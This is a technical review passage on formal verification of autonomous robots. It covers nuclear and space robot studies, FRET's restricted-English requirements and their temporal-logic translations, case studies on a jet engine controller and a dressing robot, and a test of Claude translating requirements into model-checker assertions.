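### Nuclear robots

The waste-store study was further from practical use than the debris study. Its simulated sensors have no noise and always return the same value in the same place, which is partly why Luckcuck and colleagues reviewed the position code instead of testing it. They accept that a regulator might want trials with a physical robot. The Curiosity study also took place in simulation, and the debris experiments took place only in the laboratory. These studies can show that the methods find mistakes during development, but they provide no data on how often a robot verified in this way fails in orbit or in a working nuclear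 plant.

People who work with a nuclear robot may also want it to explain its decisions. In 2025, Taylor, Luckcuck, Farrell and others published a nuclear case study on how to find out what a safety-critical system should explain. Farrell had presented explainability requirements for nuclear robots in her 2023 talk and described correct explainability as "very difficult" to formalise. For example, "The robot shall explain why it turned back" has no exact meaning until somebody decides who needs the explanation and what would satisfy them.

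Academics and Britain's civil nuclear regulator wrote a white paper together to start a discussion about verifying autonomous systems in hazardous places, according to an article by Luckcuck and Farrell for the VALU3S project. Luckcuck, Fisher and Dennis helped write the white paper, but Farrell did not. Aviation is further ahead, with a formal-methods supplement to its software standard.

### Two surveys of the field

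Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues surveyed research from 2007 to 2018 in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019). They argued that testing and simulation alone could not establish that a robot was correct or provide enough evidence for certification. Azaiez, Anisi, Farrell and Luckcuck extended the survey period to 2024 in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025). Their searches returned 20,764 results, of which 181 remained after they removed duplicates and irrelevant papers.

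Of these 181 papers, 130 used model checking, 24 used runtime verification and 18 used theorem proving. Model checking was also the most common approach in the earlier survey. The share of papers that combined different formal methods rose from 13% in the earlier survey to 17% (31 papers) in the later one.

That is only weak evidence of a trend, because the second survey used wider searches and a different procedure, and its period includes the years covered by the first. It also found that 75% of the papers used a single formal approach. This doesn't refute the 2018 argument, because a researcher who studies one component may need only one method. But if robots do require integrated methods, most of the research does not yet meet that need.

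A separate count, also 31, covers papers that applied formal methods to at least one machine-learned component. The number per year has grown since 2018 but was still no more than six in 2024.

### Learned components

In the VALU3S article, Luckcuck and Farrell recommend considering verification when choosing what kind of AI to put in a robot. Symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules or beliefs, is often easier to verify than AI that learns from data. They argue that designers should not waste the chance to check a system's decisions, and compare such a check to the test a person must pass before driving a car or flying a plane.

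They write that formal methods are "not a silver bullet" and require time, skill and a clear specification. Regulators also have to understand and accept the results.

The 2026 report from the workshop in the Netherlands, which Farrell and colleagues wrote with the participants, presents the choice as a compromise because learned software usually scales better. "Neuro-symbolic" systems try to combine the two approaches, but the group thinks their reliability is still a problem.

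The advice to prefer symbolic AI is most useful when designers have a choice. A rule-based program can decide when a rover should turn back, but few engineers would try to write explicit rules for recognising a person in a camera image. If they use a neural network instead, they still have to specify what it should do.

In her 2023 talk, Farrell argued that probability plays a much larger part in requirements for learned software than in those for other software. One of her examples required a network to reach at least X% accuracy in training and Y% in testing. The Dafny postcondition about the point cloud has to hold every time, but a network can meet a 99% accuracy requirement and still miss the astronaut in front of the robot. Some other part of the robot then has to keep the astronaut safe.

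## Writing requirements that a computer can analyse

If a neural network can miss an astronaut, the part of the robot that protects her needs its own requirement, written precisely enough to check. Much of Farrell's work since 2020 has been about writing such requirements. Her main tool is FRET, which translates FRETISH, a restricted form of English that engineers can read, into temporal logic formulas that model checkers and runtime monitors can use.

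### From restricted English to temporal logic

A FRETISH requirement has up to seven parts in a fixed order. This one, from the 2026 study of a robot that helps people to dress, applies when the robot loses track of the person:

Upon `loss_of_user_tracking` Robot shall immediately satisfy `motion_stopped`

| Field | What it gives | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The modes in which the requirement applies | Left out, so it always applies |
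| Condition | What triggers the requirement | Upon `loss_of_user_tracking` |
| Component | The part of the system responsible | Robot |
| "Shall" | The mark of a requirement | shall |
| Probability | A limit on how likely the response must be | Left out |
| Timing | When the response must happen | immediately |
| Response | What must be true | satisfy `motion_stopped` |

Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. Leaving out the timing is risky, because FRET then assumes "eventually", which sets no deadline.

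The choices for scope, condition, probability and timing together select a template, which is a formula with gaps for the names. If *L* means that tracking is lost and *S* means that the robot is stationary, the example becomes

G((¬*L* ∧ X *L*) ⇒ X *S*) ∧ (*L* ⇒ *S*)

where X means "at the next moment". The first half states that if tracking works now and fails at the next moment, the robot must be stationary at that next moment. The second half covers a run that starts with tracking already lost. "Immediately" means within the same step of the model, so the formula doesn't limit how many milliseconds a real robot takes to stop.

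"Upon" refers only to the moment when a condition becomes true. "Whenever" refers to every moment at which it is true, and would give the simpler formula G(*L* ⇒ *S*). The difference matters in a run like this:

| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking lost? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Robot stationary? | no | yes | yes | no |

The robot stops at moment 1, just as tracking fails, so the run satisfies the "upon" version. At moment 3 it starts moving again without knowing where the person is, which violates the "whenever" version. The researchers chose "upon", so this requirement alone would not prevent such a restart. The original English requirement was to "immediately stop robot motion", and it did not specify when the robot could restart.

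### An aircraft engine controller

At Maynooth, Farrell and her VALU3S colleagues used FRET on the software that controls a civil jet engine. They started from 14 requirements written in English, 20 outline test cases and a design, all supplied by an aerospace company's research centre in Ireland (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021, *FRETting about Requirements*). They met the company's engineers for an hour a month over ten months, with extra meetings when necessary.

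The first requirement began: "Under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands, control objectives shall be satisfied". The team could translate this into FRETISH almost word for word, but each phrase simply became the name of a true-or-false variable. They then had to find out what the phrases meant:

- **"Sensor faults"** meant that a reading was too far from its normal value, or that there was no reading.
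- **"Tracking pilot commands"** meant that the pilot had changed the thrust setting and the engine had to move from the old thrust to the new one.
- **"Control objectives"** meant limits on settling time, overshoot and steady-state error. The English gave these three as examples, but there turned out to be no others.

The meetings also revealed a condition that the English text had left out. The requirement applies from when a measured value differs too much from its reference value until the gap is small enough again. The team put such details into 28 child requirements, which brought the total to 42. They acknowledged that they had at first misunderstood some of the original text.

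The company's engineers said FRET was useful because it "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of a requirement. They already knew other formal tools, so their view is only modest evidence that a beginner would find FRET easy. FRETISH could not express "for every sensor", so the team wrote `sensorValue(S)` and relied on readers to know that S could be any of four sensors.

FRET records which child requirement belongs to which parent but doesn't check that the child's content follows from the parent's. Farrell and colleagues thought the link looked like refinement, and wrote an invariant connecting the variable `sensorfaults` to its detailed definition, much like the gluing invariants in Event-B. A later study, summarised in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, partly tested this idea. The team formalised 121 requirements for a hospital ventilator and used some of them to build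 an Event-B model. Some parent-child pairs fitted refinement, but in others the parent and child belonged at the same level of detail. The team also had to add a clock, because Event-B has no built-in way to express time.

### Removing repetition

The detailed engine requirements were repetitive. Nine definitions appeared 132 times in total, and two of them appeared in all 28 child requirements, so correcting either one could require 28 edits. Farrell had measured the same kind of copying in Event-B projects for her thesis. Luckcuck recalls on his *Research* page that the repetition reminded him of an undergraduate module on refactoring, which means reorganising a program without changing what it does.

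In *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?*, Luckcuck, Farrell and Sheridan (2022) adapted four refactorings to FRETISH. An engineer can extract a definition into a requirement of its own, merge it back, move it to another requirement or rename a requirement. The team used extraction on the engine controller so that each definition appeared only once. For example, they created a requirement called `SENSOR_FAULTS` and replaced every copy of its definition with that name. Extraction added nine requirements but made 12 of the child requirements redundant, so the total fell from 42 to 39.

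Some extractions needed care. For example, the definition of "tracking pilot commands" included both a condition and a response, which was to change to the new thrust. The team extracted only the condition. If they had moved the response too, the thrust could have changed under the new requirement even when no sensor was faulty.

The team then used Spot, a library that compares temporal formulas, to check whether refactoring had changed the requirements' meaning. Of 30 requirements, 24 were equivalent to their originals. The other six were stronger, because each now included all three control objectives instead of one. No such check exists for refactoring requirements written in ordinary English. But the team had to replace the detailed terms with true-or-false variables before Spot could process the formulas, so the check covered the logical structure but not the arithmetic inside the definitions.

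They did this by hand. Luckcuck then built Mu-FRET, a version of FRET that can extract part of a requirement and verify that the behaviour hasn't changed. In *Mu-FRET* (2026), Luckcuck, Sheridan and colleagues present a catalogue of refactorings and test them on examples from aerospace and medicine. The dressing-robot team had the same problem with repetition. One two-stage recovery procedure appeared in five of their requirements, and they plan to try Mu-FRET.

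### Requirements with probabilities

Until recently, FRET could not express a requirement such as "detect the person with probability at least 0.99". In *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, Anastasia Mavridou (NASA's Ames Research Center), Farrell, Gricel Vázquez (York) and colleagues added probabilities and the word "whenever" to FRET.

They had to decide where in the sentence the probability should go. Suppose a robot must stop within one second of losing track of a person, with probability at least 0.9. Suppose also that tracking fails in only 5% of runs, and that the robot never stops when it does. There were three candidate positions:

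- **At the start of the sentence**, the probability covers the whole requirement. In 95% of runs tracking never fails, so nothing goes wrong, and this dangerous robot passes.
- **Just before the response**, the probability covers a plain fact about one moment, such as "the robot is stationary". The fact is either true or false at that moment, so its probability is 1 or 0 and the threshold has no effect.
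- **Just before the timing**, the probability covers what happens after tracking fails. The robot fails the requirement, as it should.

The team chose the position before the timing. Temporal logics for probability commonly put it there too.

FRET previously had 160 templates, one for each combination of eight scope options, two condition options and ten timing options. "Whenever" added 80 and the probability field added 320, making 560. An algorithm builds each formula from smaller pieces. The team proved that the formula is always grammatical, but this doesn't guarantee that it has the right meaning.

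To test the meanings, they generated more than 7,000 small random models, each with several possible runs and a probability for every step. A separate program used the template to determine whether a requirement should hold in a model. PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, then evaluated the formula on the same model, and any disagreement indicated a mistake. One mistake affected requirements that apply "in" a particular mode. The early formula took effect only if the mode eventually ended, so a system that stayed in the mode for ever could violate the requirement undetected. The team noted that this was easy to miss by eye because the right and wrong formulas look alike. The tests were not exhaustive, and because the same people designed both sides of the comparison, the tests could have missed a misunderstanding built into both.

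The team also tried to write 391 existing requirements in the new FRETISH and succeeded with 334, or 85%. Most of the failures involved timing that FRET did not already support, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units". The sample left out requirements that the underlying logic cannot express, so the success rate for all probabilistic requirements would be lower.

The 334 requirements included all 21 from the aerospace company RTX, for an aircraft that taxis, takes off and lands by itself. The team and RTX spent about 30 hours confirming that the formal versions had the intended meaning, even though RTX's expert knew formal logic. Even so, one published example gives a probability "greater than 0.99%" in English but 0.9999 in FRETISH. RTX gave generally positive feedback but warned that conditions and modes have subtleties that a novice would not guess.

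### A robot that helps people to dress

Chakraborty and colleagues started from 146 English requirements based on an analysis of what could go wrong while a robot dresses someone. They formalised all of them as 117 distinct FRETISH requirements.

The total fell because the team merged more requirements than it split. One hazard was a person obstructing the robot's path. The original advice was to track the person, warn them at a boundary and/or provide an emergency stop. The team split this into three requirements. One, to pause and remind the person to keep still, matched a requirement from a different hazard, so the team counted the two as one.

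However, different requirements can end up as the same formula. One English requirement was that the robot should listen for speech while playing audio, and another was that it should stop the audio when the person spoke. Both became the same formula about stopping the audio, which left out the requirement to listen.

Two researchers wrote the formal versions over ten weeks and spent about ten hours discussing unclear points with an expert on the robot. They had to replace vague words with numbers. "Timely" became five ticks of the model's clock in one requirement and 30 seconds in others. Detecting possible collisions with "a high level of accuracy" became detecting them with a probability of at least 0.9. The numbers came from the expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory.

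The figure of 0.9 is one person's judgement, and putting it in a formula can make it look better founded than it is. Missing one possible collision in ten might be acceptable if the robot only brushes a sleeve, but not if it could hit someone in the face. The study has no injury data to justify the number. But "high" was a judgement too, and nobody can test a robot against it, whereas other experts can dispute 0.9 and engineers can measure whether a robot achieves it. Chakraborty and colleagues accept that FRET cannot choose the number, and warn that a valid formal requirement "is not necessarily a correct requirement". Using 0.9 is reasonable, but only if somebody goes on to compare it with evidence.

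This particular requirement has a more basic problem. With shorter names, its formula is

P≥1[G(*possible collision* ⇒ P≥0.9[*detected*])]

The requirement combines the threshold with "immediately", so the inner part of the formula describes a single moment and is either true or false. This is why Mavridou and her colleagues had decided against putting the probability just before the response. The formula therefore requires the robot to detect every possible collision, and changing 0.9 to 0.5 would make no difference. Chakraborty and colleagues probably intended something else, because they describe the threshold as limiting how likely the response must be. The threshold would have an effect with a timing such as "at the next timepoint".

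The team also used FRET to check realisability, or whether any robot could satisfy all the requirements in a group, and found a contradiction. One requirement was that the robot confirm a command immediately if it was ambiguous or risky. Two others were that it use several forms of input before confirming, one if a spoken command was incomplete and the other if there was too much background noise. If a command was both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot would have to confirm it immediately but also wait for further input.

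The proposed correction changes the first requirement so that the robot uses several forms of input before confirming an ambiguous or risky command. But in FRETISH, a robot can satisfy a "before" requirement by never confirming, so the correction also means the robot no longer has to confirm such commands. The team ran the check again but did not report the result.

In four of the six categories of requirement, the check also found problems at the first moment of a run, apparently because nobody had fully specified the robot's starting state. Some checks ran out of time. The team checked each category separately, so they could have missed contradictions between categories. The tool also does not take probabilities into account.

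### Language models as translators

In all these studies, people translated the English by hand. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could do the translation. Their system, SpecVerify, gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet an English requirement and the program's C code. Claude writes a semi-formal specification and turns it into assertions, which are statements that must be true at given points in the program. ESBMC, a model checker for C programs, then searches for violations of these assertions within a limited number of steps.

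They tested it on 58 requirements for nine control systems from Lockheed Martin:

| | SpecVerify | NASA's CoCoSim |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements verified | 27 (46.5%) | 27 (46.5%) |
| False positives | 0 | 2 |
| False negatives | 2 | 6 |

SpecVerify equalled CoCoSim with an automatic translation, which was a good result because people using CoCoSim must write the requirements in FRETISH and match their terms to the program's variables. SpecVerify also avoided a mistake in the earlier CoCoSim work, where somebody had connected part of a check to the wrong value.

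The 46.5% that Wang and colleagues call "verification accuracy" doesn't measure how accurately Claude translated, since most of the remaining cases failed because the checker ran out of time. Of the 27 successes, 13 came from a single system that the researchers label as training cases. Without it, both tools verified 14 of 45 requirements, or 31%. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work with the model checker, adds that a single percentage doesn't distinguish a missed safety violation from a false alarm.

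For 46 of the 58 requirements (79%), Claude's assertions were logically equivalent to the properties that people had written. This is a better measure of the translation, but the researchers did much of the comparison by hand, so it involved some judgement.

SpecVerify also found a fault that CoCoSim had missed, in an algorithm that picks the middle of three values. If one value is enormous, rounding makes the other two look equally far from the average, and the program can pick the wrong one. SpecVerify found this mainly because of its checker, ESBMC, rather than its language model. ESBMC calculates with the same rounding as the real program, whereas CoCoSim uses exact fractions.

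Some disagreements with the human-written properties began with the documents. One document partly misdescribed how a system compares three redundant signals, and Claude followed it. In another case, the CoCoSim team had assumed that an aircraft weighs more than zero, which the document never stated and Claude didn't add. At Maynooth, questions of this kind went to the company's engineers. SpecVerify produced a specification that people could have reviewed, but in the experiment it went straight to the next step.

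ESBMC can prove that a program satisfies an assertion, but the proof would be valid even if the assertion were based on a wrong description of the signals. Choosing the right assertion requires knowing what the system is for. A language model might help by generating questions about suspicious passages, and Wang and colleagues want to add such questions in future.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the models in this experiment with much stronger ones, so 79% is a poor guide to what language models can do now. More recent work is more ambitious. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracts requirements from ordinary documents, sets aside those that cannot be tested on a given model of the system, and translates the rest into queries for a model checker. In three scenarios, it reliably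 filtered out the untestable requirements and produced queries with the correct meaning. Comparing the queries with reference answers character by character greatly understated its performance, because different formulas can mean the same thing. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) also starts from unrestricted English, whereas FRET needs an engineer to write FRETISH first.

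One can therefore ask whether restricted English is still necessary. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues report that in one of their projects, language models translated requirements much more accurately when they went through FRETISH than when they went directly to logic. They give no figures for that project, and the 18–43% improvements they cite from using an intermediate step come from a study of translating program code. Stronger models may no longer need the extra step to get the logic right, but an engineer who has to approve a requirement will still find "Upon `loss_of_user_tracking`" much easier to question than the formula.
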